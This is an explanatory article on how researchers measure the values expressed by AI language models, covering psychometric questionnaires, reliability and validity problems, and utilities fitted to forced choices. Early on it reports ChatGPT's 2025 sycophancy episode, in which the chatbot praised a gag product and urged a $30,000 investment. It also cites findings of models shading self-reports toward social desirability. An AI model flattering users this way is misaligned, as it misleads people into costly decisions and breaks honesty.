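# Measuring the Values of AI Systems and How They Change with Context

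## What it means to measure an AI system's values

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes replies to what people type. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on such models. Many questions people ask them have no purely factual answer, so a reply has to weigh some considerations more heavily than others. Research on the values of AI systems tries to find out which considerations a model's replies favour, how strongly, and how consistently. Researchers give models questionnaires from human psychology, force them to choose between outcomes, label the values expressed in their conversations with real users, and audit their training data and their answers to political questions.

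Suppose a user asks an AI system for feedback on a small business plan. The user is clearly excited and intends to spend their savings on it, but the plan leaves out a large cost. The system can open with the missing cost, praise the idea first and then raise the cost gently, or praise the idea and never mention the cost. Each reply reflects a different tradeoff between encouragement and accuracy.

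A version of this case happened in public in spring 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that a user pitched ChatGPT a gag product, literal "shit on a stick", and the chatbot called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Researchers call this failing sycophancy, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to give answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Whether the episode shows that ChatGPT "valued" flattery depends on what "valued" means.

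### Four senses of "the model's values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values". People use the word for at least four different things.

*Intended values* are what the developer wants. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish theirs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and rules out even the white lie of praising a gift one dislikes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, already contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic" when the flattering update went out. A written intention is therefore poor evidence about output, and the companies concede this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*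 (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and gives reasons why models fall short of it. Training can lag behind a revised text or teach something that conflicts with it, and training never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers in new situations.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They assembled 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply from 1 to 7, counting only 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was grading its own replies, complied 89% of the time. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, which mean little because the prompts weren't weighted by importance or by how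 often such requests occur, and the older models were trained on older versions of the Spec.

*Values in the training data* are the judgments reflected in the text. If the example replies in a dataset mostly defer to the user, deference is one of the dataset's values, whether or not anyone at the company noticed.

*Stated values* are the values a model reports when asked directly. A fluent answer is easy to produce, because a model trained on a description of its own good character can repeat that description regardless of what it does elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports match what happens inside it.

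*Expressed values* are considerations about what is good or important that are stated or evident in a model's output. The term implies nothing about the model's inner states. Expressed values can appear when a model describes itself, but most appear in ordinary work, such as the feedback on the business plan. There, ChatGPT expressed a preference for pleasing the user over warning them.

### How training shapes what a model writes

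Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. The resulting base model has absorbed many human viewpoints and has no particular manner of its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses from humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Human feedback is one of those signals. Written specifications enter training partly through the data. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to generate practice conversations, responses and rankings of responses, which help train later versions.

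The April 2025 episode shows how a small change to this machinery can alter expressed values. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

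Researchers can study which training stage matters most directly on small open models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at many points during training. They drew five replies to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. They call the average of these probabilities the model's value on the topic. Supervised fine-tuning changed these values quickly. They fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 base model separately on two datasets, neither of which was meant to teach it a view on immigration. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within about the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely changed that probability but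 raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues also report that preference optimisation, the later stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rarely realigns these values. They attribute this to the standard pairs, whose two answers usually express much the same values and so do little to shift the model's own. There were exceptions. One optimisation method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is not small compared with the fine-tuning figures. Preference optimisation could also reshape the model when they built pairs that did differ in values. That fits with OpenAI's experience, where a change in reward signals was enough. Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining's contribution to future work.

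### Schwartz's ten basic values

To label the values a model expresses, researchers need a list of values, and they most readily borrow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance from person to person, and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and ensuring that groups survive.

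| Value | Central goal | Position on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking, choosing and exploring for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
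| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

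The order of the values in the table matters because Schwartz arranges them in a circle, so universalism, at the bottom, sits next to self-direction, at the top. Neighbouring values share a motivation, so seeking power and seeking achievement tend to help each other. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing personal success gets in the way of helping someone else. Two dimensions summarise the circle: self-enhancement against self-transcendence, and openness to change against conservation.

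If voting for a left-wing party correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, this structure predicts that the correlations for the other values will fall steadily as one moves round the circle from universalism to security. Schwartz reports evidence for the structure from samples in 67 nations. To check that the survey was complete, researchers in 18 countries added values they thought it had missed, and the additions fitted under the existing ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

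A ready-made list of values with known relations between them appeals to anyone testing a model. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), for instance, has a model mark each of the ten values as one to encourage (+1), treat neutrally (0) or discourage (−1) when advising a particular user. The model then writes the advice, and the researchers check whether it reflects those scores. For the business plan, a model might mark security as +1 and then write three warm paragraphs that don't mention the missing cost.

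Schwartz's list is far from a perfect fit for language models. Schwartz grounds the circle in bodily needs and in the conflicts people run into when they act on their values, and a language model has no body. If a model's answers fall into the same circle, they may simply reproduce a pattern in human writing. The list also has no separate heading for accuracy, which is one of the two values at stake in the business-plan case.

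### Judging a test that has no answer key

Unlike a mathematics test, a test of values has no answer key, because people disagree about how much weight each value should get and no further fact settles the matter for everyone. OpenAI makes the same point when it argues that a model cannot determine which ethical trade-offs to make through intelligence alone. Scoring a model by how closely it matches human answers does not solve the problem, since someone must still choose which humans to compare it with. Without a key, researchers can only check whether a test gives consistent results and whether those results predict anything, which psychologists call reliability and predictive validity.

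*Reliability* is whether a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. A model that rates honesty as very important should not call it unimportant when the question is reworded. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks this by rewriting test items while keeping their meaning.

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a high benevolence score is weak evidence that a model values benevolence if the model agrees with every statement on the questionnaire. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality.

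*Convergent validity* is whether different measures of the same thing agree, and it is one kind of evidence for construct validity. A model that rates security above stimulation on a questionnaire should also tend to pick the safer of two outcomes.

*Criterion validity* is whether a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. A model with a high honesty score should be more likely to tell the user about the missing cost. Several papers call this "ecological" or "predictive" validity. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that models assign when generating text, and concludes that the questionnaires misrepresent how the models behave.

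Economists have worked without a key for decades, because they survey people about the worth of things that no market prices, such as clean rivers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, carried their methods over to language models. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various levels of annual tax. No one knows the right price. But the share of yes votes should at least fall as the tax rises, and for some models it did not. At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, even at $3,000 a year for five years. When Alexander and Kling asked it instead for the most the household should pay, at a higher income, its median answers lay between $575 and $1,650. The two formats contradict each other, which is a failure of convergent validity. Letting the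 model reason before it named a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8, and that is a reliability problem too. (The prompts always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling had not yet tried the reverse order, so some of the flat yes-voting could be an effect of layout.)

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations were roughly four and six times the human averages. The tests show only that a set of answers is consistent, so they cannot establish whether the models or the people are nearer the truth. A model that flattered every user to the same degree would be perfectly reliable. This is why criterion validity matters so much, but it is also the hardest of the four to establish, because a model never pays the tax. The nearest substitute is to compare what a model recommends or professes with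 what it does when carrying out a task.

### Stable properties or responses to a setting

One disagreement runs through nearly all of this research: whether values belong to a model, or to a model in a setting.

Under Schwartz's definition, a person's goal counts as a value only if it carries over from one situation to the next. Anthropic wants Claude's values to carry over too. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's character and values should stay fundamentally the same across creative writing, philosophy, technical problems and emotional conversations, while its tone adapts. If models work this way, a questionnaire samples values the model brings to every setting, and variation between settings is either noise or a fault in training.

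*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) takes the opposite view and describes a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". On this account, a question with no surrounding task is just another context, and the answer is no better a guide to what the model is really like than answers given in other contexts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes a position between the two. It proposes treating a model as a population of people instead of a single person, and writes value expression as v = C(P, E), where P is the tendency stored in the trained weights, E is the context and C is the course of the model's reasoning. The output varies around a centre set by the weights. The equation settles little because it doesn't specify how much each input contributes, which is what the two sides disagree about.

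A model can have stable values and still give different answers in different settings. A good adviser would speak more gently to a hobbyist than to someone about to mortgage a house, out of the same concern for both. Stable values are harder to reconcile with a verdict that changes just because the request arrives as part of another task, when the plan and the stakes are the same. Values can also be partly stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* finds that models keep much the same overall ranking of 50 outcomes across settings, but the amount of one outcome they trade for another changes by large factors. Human values change too. Schwartz describes people coming to care more about what their jobs and circumstances let them pursue, but they have to live in those circumstances first, while a model can meet a new setting in its next prompt.

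## Human value questionnaires given to models

The most direct way to measure a model's values is to give it a questionnaire that psychologists or sociologists wrote for people. Researchers choose the questionnaire, turn its items into prompts, collect answers, combine them into scores and compare the scores with people's. Choices at each step can change the result, and few studies check by how much. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring a model's values or cultural leanings and found that only three came with statistics on how repeatable the measurements were.

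### From questionnaire item to prompt

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the values on Schwartz's circle. Each item describes what matters to a person, such as looking after the people they are close to. Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One version has 40 items covering the ten basic values, a later one has 57 items covering the refined list of 19 values, and a short one has 21 items.

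Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey have asked people in dozens of countries about family, work, religion and politics, and recorded each answer as a number. Researchers usually compare a model's answers with a country's, question by question.

Some survey questions make no sense for a model. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) drops those about income, health and personal experience and changes "your life" to "human life" in others, so that models refuse less often. This left 143 questions. A typical prompt asks how important family is in human life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all), and tells the model to answer with only a number. The rewording gets answers, but it also changes the question. People taking the survey report what they themselves care about, while a model could treat the prompt as a factual question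 about what people in general care about.

Researchers also have to decide whether to put the whole questionnaire into one conversation or start a new one for each item. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it responds to, which can make later answers more consistent and more flattering to the model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Salecha and colleagues that models' answers to personality questions shift by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable end as items accumulate.

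### Getting a number out of the model

Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to "4", 0.5 to "5" and 0.3 to "6" for one PVQ item. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it returns 5 every time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a hundred runs give roughly twenty 4s, fifty 5s and thirty 6s. A researcher with access to the probabilities can compute the average answer, 5.1, without sampling.

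Greedy decoding takes little compute, but it makes a model that would agree with a statement 51% of the time appear to always agree. Reading the probabilities avoids this, but companies that sell access to their models rarely expose them. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the answer favored by the first token's probabilities can differ from the one the model writes out in full.

The layout of a question also affects a model's answer. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues gave LLaMA-30B 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Most of this bias came from the letters rather than the position of the options. In another study, GPT-4 picked the same position up to 91.67% of the time. Telling a model that the options are in random order does not help,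 and repeating a prompt in a single layout makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Asking each question with the options in every order and averaging the results does help, though it doubles the number of prompts for a two-option question.

### Scoring and centring

To score the PVQ, researchers average the respondent's ratings of the items for each value. They then subtract the respondent's average over all items, a step called centring. If a model's ratings average 5.5 on benevolence items, 2.5 on power items and 4.5 over all items, its centred scores are 5.5 − 4.5 = +1.0 for benevolence and 2.5 − 4.5 = −2.0 for power.

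Centring corrects for differences in how respondents use the scale. A second model that rated every item one point lower would score 4.5 for benevolence, 1.5 for power and 3.5 overall. Its raw scores would make it look less benevolent than the first model, but its centred scores would be the same, +1.0 for benevolence and −2.0 for power, because it has the same priorities. Relative scores are the ones that matter in Schwartz's theory, which concerns priorities because people usually act on one value at the expense of another.

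Centred scores cannot show how strongly a respondent holds values overall. A model that answers 4 to every question scores zero on all ten values. This looks like a perfectly balanced outlook, but the model's answers may not depend on the questions. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory, and five returned the same number for every item.

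### What happens without forced multiple choice

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known reliability test of this kind of work. It used the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The paper found 12 others that had given the quiz to a language model, and 10 of them had used prompts designed to force a choice.

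Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. The most compliant model, an early Mistral 7B, picked an option 75.8% of the time. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not hold opinions, and in 63% it argued both sides. Only 6% were refusals. So for most of these models, a position on the compass reflected choices they did not make by default.

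The wording used to force an answer also mattered. When the prompt insisted on an answer, GPT-3.5 gave a usable one at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to answer, but not when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

Röttger and colleagues then tested small changes of wording. They wrote ten versions of the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion", and gave them to GPT-3.5 and Mistral, the two models that had produced the most usable answers. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" each proposition and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. These scores are further apart than the positions the quiz's makers gave Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did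 so on 14.

Finally, they removed the options and asked the two models to write something, such as a blog post, giving their opinion of the proposition. The prompt still required a clear stance, so the main change was the format. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its classifications matched human labels at least 99% of the time in a check. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement, though some should have if the models had simply been erratic. The one-way shift suggests that the models agreed too readily when picking options or disagreed too readily when writing, but the experiment cannot show which.

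These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and manageable basis for comparing many models, and cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different political tests. The data from Röttger and colleagues partly support this defence, because both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. The quiz may show a model's rough political leaning even if its exact coordinates mean little. But if several tests all force a choice, their agreement can't show how forcing it affects the answers. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that match how people use them, and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

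### Whether a model's values fit together

Schwartz's circle allows a more demanding test than repeating a question. Someone who rates power highly is unlikely to rate benevolence highly too, so a coherent respondent's answers should show the same links and conflicts between values as people's answers do. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) checked this by giving the 57-item PVQ to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and comparing the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

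They ran each of five prompts 300 times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). One prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Each of the other four also told the model to answer as a particular person, who was either someone with a certain name, someone of a certain age, gender, occupation and hobby, a character the model had made up earlier, or someone devoted to one value, such as obeying all rules and laws (a "value anchor" prompt).

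Most combinations of model and prompt ranked the values much as people do, often with a rank correlation above 0.8, where 1 means an identical order. The clearest exception was GPT-4 with the plain instructions. It ranked obeying rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th out of 19, while people rank them 16th and first.

To compare the structure of the answers, Rozen and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of values correlated across the 300 runs. They drew a flat map that places strongly correlated values close together. For people, the values form a rough circle. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances between matching points, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The total ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain instructions and from 0.12 to 0.71 with names, and was at most 0.23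 with value anchors.

The anchors worked because models rated the anchored value highest and gave other values lower ratings the farther they were from it on the circle. The prompts contained no information about which values are neighbours, so the models must have learned this pattern in training.

The poor results with plain instructions are harder to interpret. Measuring a correlation between two values requires respondents who differ from one another. The human data come from thousands of different people, while 300 runs of the plain prompt are more like one respondent answering 300 times, with differences that come mostly from random sampling. In one case, a model's answers on some values did not vary at all, so Rozen and colleagues could not compute correlations. With the anchors, the researchers supplied the missing variety. The test therefore shows that these models can portray people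 with different priorities, but it provides much less evidence about the values a model expresses when nobody assigns it a character.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used models to simulate human survey respondents. They gave the 40-item PVQ to seven open models and told each to imagine being ten characters in turn, one for each of Schwartz's ten values, who greatly value power, tradition and so on. Every model's answers reproduced Schwartz's circle of values. To make the simulated population more realistic, they drew on human studies in which up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, and filled that share with answers the model gave without a value prompt. This raised the average match with the human value structure to 82.8 out of 100, from 79.4 for an equal mix of the ten characters. The method may be useful for simulating surveys whether or not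 the model has values of its own.

### Matching the averages but not the people

A model can match human averages and still misrepresent how people's opinions are related. Suppose a survey asks 100 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they agree that religion should play a larger role in society and that mothers of young children should stay at home. Fifty people answer 8 to both and fifty answer 2 to both, so each statement averages 5. If a model answers 8 to the first and 2 to the second in fifty runs, and the reverse in another fifty, it matches the average and spread of human answers to each statement. But its answers to the two statements are negatively correlated, while the human answers are positively correlated.

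Libovický shows that the usual ways of comparing models with survey data miss this kind of error. One common measure is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the human average, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1. Another, KL divergence, compares the whole distribution of answers to each question. Both would be zero in the example because they treat each question separately. Libovický therefore adds a "self-correlation distance", which compares two tables. One contains the correlations between all pairs of questions across human respondents, and the other contains the same correlations across runs of the model. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

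Libovický applied these measures to four small open models in English, German and Czech. The models gave a number either immediately or after reasoning, with greedy decoding or sampling. The human answers came from six countries (five, according to the abstract): the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. The table shows some of the results for English prompts and American respondents, with differences between countries for comparison.

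| Comparison with American respondents | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| British respondents | 0.009 | 0.79 |
| Iranian respondents | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, reasoning first, sampling | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Mistral, reasoning first, greedy | 0.188 | not computed |
| Mistral, number only, sampling | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first, sampling | 0.059 | 1.29 |
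| Qwen, number only, sampling | 0.074 | 2.13 |

Measured by averages, Mistral with reasoning and sampling is about as close to Americans as Germans are to Czechs (0.024). With greedy decoding, the same model looks four times as far from Americans as Iranians are. Someone who tried only one of these settings could conclude either that the model is close to Americans or that it is far from them.

The models seem to match the correlations between people's answers less well than they match the averages. Any two of the six countries are at most 0.95 apart in self-correlation distance, while every model setting is at least 1.17 from the Americans. The setting that best matches the averages matches the correlations less well than Mistral's number-only answers do. Its answers are too strongly correlated, especially on social and political attitudes. Mistral's simulated respondents combined opinions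 that don't usually go together less often than real people do.

Libovický ran the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, so part of this rigidity may come from models making their later answers fit their earlier ones. The method also treats each run as a separate respondent, which raises the same difficulty as Rozen and colleagues' plain prompt. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a small average difference as proof that a model answers like a population.

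Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, drawing at least 100 samples and reporting several measures. Most earlier studies that compared models with surveys used between one and ten samples, but the mean squared difference settled only after about 100 and KL divergence after several hundred. The evidence for reasoning first is weaker. It helped Mistral and Llama 3 when their answers were sampled, but it raised the mean squared difference for EuroLLM from 0.059 to 0.125.

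### Whether a human scale measures the same thing in a model

A questionnaire may measure something different in models than in people, even when a model's answers are stable. Psychologists accept the PVQ because studies of people support it, but those studies can't show that a model's ratings have the same causes as a person's.

Meyer and colleagues found a way to test part of this. Many personality scales include reverse-keyed items, which describe the opposite of the trait. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 and 2. Someone who agrees with everything might answer 4 and 4. Meyer and colleagues model an answer as

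x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, and b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale. Averaging removes most of the noise, leaving θ + b for the ordinary items and 2m − θ + b for the reversed ones. Half the difference between these two averages, added to the midpoint, gives the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias. The anxious person gets a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. The person who agrees with everything gets a trait score of 3, exactly the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

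If respondents differ mainly in the trait being measured, those who score high on the ordinary items should score low on the reversed ones. The correlation between the two sets of neuroticism items was −0.82 among 20,993 people but +0.68 among the 56 models. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Proprietary models, the most capable in the study, tended to show less bias than other models but more than the average person.

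Response bias can also raise a scale's reliability score. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who rate one item on a scale highly also rate the others highly. A shared trait produces that pattern, but so does a habit of agreeing. Across 29 personality and risk scales, Meyer and colleagues could predict almost all of a scale's apparent reliability in models from the share of its items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions.

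They didn't test the PVQ, so their percentages may not apply to it. But the PVQ's items all describe people who hold the value in question, so it has no reversed items to reveal the bias. Centring removes a bias that is equal on every item, because in Meyer and colleagues' equation such a bias adds the same amount to a value's average and to the overall average, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. It does not remove a bias that varies from item to item, such as a preference for whatever sounds most respectable.

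There is evidence that response biases differ between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on values, personality, emotion and other subjects. A single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end more readily endorsed statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end more readily endorsed socially desirable statements. Ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the dimension. Still, two models could differ on a questionnaire about empathy, for instance, largely because one company trained its model not to talk as though it had feelings.

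*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites work in which models agreed with both an item and its opposite, and in which their answers lacked the factor structure found in people's answers, even when Cronbach's alpha seemed acceptable. Didenko and colleagues report that on STONIC, a benchmark that tests models through several question formats, the median rank correlation between a model's PVQ answers and the values in its free-text responses to situations was 0.04.

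The order in which models rank can be more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues designed a test made up of choices between two defensible actions and gave it to 20 models. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature moved the scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A test like this can support the claim that one model leans further in some direction than another, even when neither score means much alone. It doesn't show what the models are leaning towards, since a stable bias would also produce a stable order.

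### Value Portrait

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the questionnaire method by replacing its items. The PVQ items are abstract, and models were probably trained on them. Existing alternatives use more concrete text, but annotators or models decide which value each text expresses. Han and colleagues checked 20 items from each of two such datasets by asking people how much they identified with them. Only one item from the first dataset and two from the second appealed to people who held the labelled value.

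The items come from 104 real questions. Half came from conversations with chatbots, and half from people asking other people for advice, on Reddit or in the newspaper column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, which made 520 items. An average of 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and all the raters filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply became an item for security, for example, if its similarity ratings correlated with the raters' security scores, with a threshold of 0.3.

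Models answer the same question as the raters. Han and colleagues used three wordings of the prompt, each with the options in two orders, then averaged the six results and centred the scores. Most of the 44 models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. The size of these differences varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus's scores ranged from +0.79 on security to −0.44 on power, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores all fell between −0.03 and +0.07. Letting a model reason first tended to raise its benevolence score, from 0.65 to 0.95 in the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

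This is an improvement over asking annotators what a text seems to express, but some of the resulting labels are strange. When one user asked what to do about feeling lonely, the reply suggested getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. That reply correlated at +0.49 with achievement and −0.34 with benevolence. Han and colleagues see such natural replies as a strength, because advice written to express a particular value sounded forced and rarely appealed to people who held it.

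Chance is another possible explanation. With 46 raters, an unrelated reply and value will show a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction about 4% of the time. There are 5,200 pairings of a reply with a value, so around 220 would reach that threshold by chance alone. Han and colleagues found 549, so up to two in five of the labels could be noise. They point out that when a reply correlates with two values in the same direction, those values usually sit close together on Schwartz's circle. This is only weak evidence against chance, because the raters' own values already follow the circle. A reply that correlates with benevolence by luck will therefore tend to correlate with universalism too.

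Han and colleagues report reliability figures from 0.76 to 0.96, calculated across models, which call for the same caution as other alphas. Their scoring keeps only the replies that correlate positively with a value, so each scale again lacks reversed items. A general tendency to rate replies high or low could therefore raise alpha even if the replies reflected no shared value. The replies with strong negative correlations might have served as reversed items.

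A deeper problem is that these questionnaires infer values from replies using a link found in people, which may not hold in models. People who care about security may rate a reply highly because it sounds safe, while a model may do so because the reply resembles advice that its training rewarded. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Alternatively, the benevolence items may not capture benevolence in a model, or the score may have had little room to rise, since benevolence was already GPT-4o's highest-scoring value.

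Value Portrait also relies on self-report. Its items look like conversations, but the model only rates how close a reply written by GPT-4o is to the model's "own thoughts" and never writes a reply itself.

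## Utilities fitted to forced choices

Questionnaires depend on a model's description of itself. Researchers can avoid this by making the model choose between outcomes and inferring its priorities from the choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. From the choices they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes a model chooses more readily. (The term comes from decision theory and doesn't imply utilitarian ethics.) They concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that some of the values are alarming. For example, they calculated that GPT-4o values one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The evidence that models rank outcomes consistently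 is much stronger than the evidence for ratios like this one.

### From choices to utilities

The prompt presents both options as observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and allows only the answers "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues gave a model each pair 20 times, 10 in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

Models don't choose the same way every time, so the researchers need a formula that turns utilities into probabilities. They use one named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats an outcome's utility as a quantity that varies from one choice to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each choice, imagine drawing one value from A's curve and another, independently, from B's. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher value. The difference between the two draws also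 follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB², and A wins whenever the difference is above zero. So

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The formula gives Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, so the model should choose A in roughly three trials out of four. If both standard deviations were 2, the probability would drop to 0.64. Now suppose a third outcome, C, has a mean of 2, and all three standard deviations are 1. The model should choose C over A 76% of the time and C over B 92% of the time. The formula predicts the second figure even if nobody has asked the model to choose between C and B, so the method can be tested by asking.

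To fit the formula, a computer finds the μ and σ for each outcome that make the predicted choices best match the observed ones. Only the gaps between the means matter, since adding 5 to all of them would change no prediction. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean that a model is averse to an outcome. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to 8,965 of them, about 7%. They started with random pairs, then concentrated on outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far, because comparing them gives the most information about the order.

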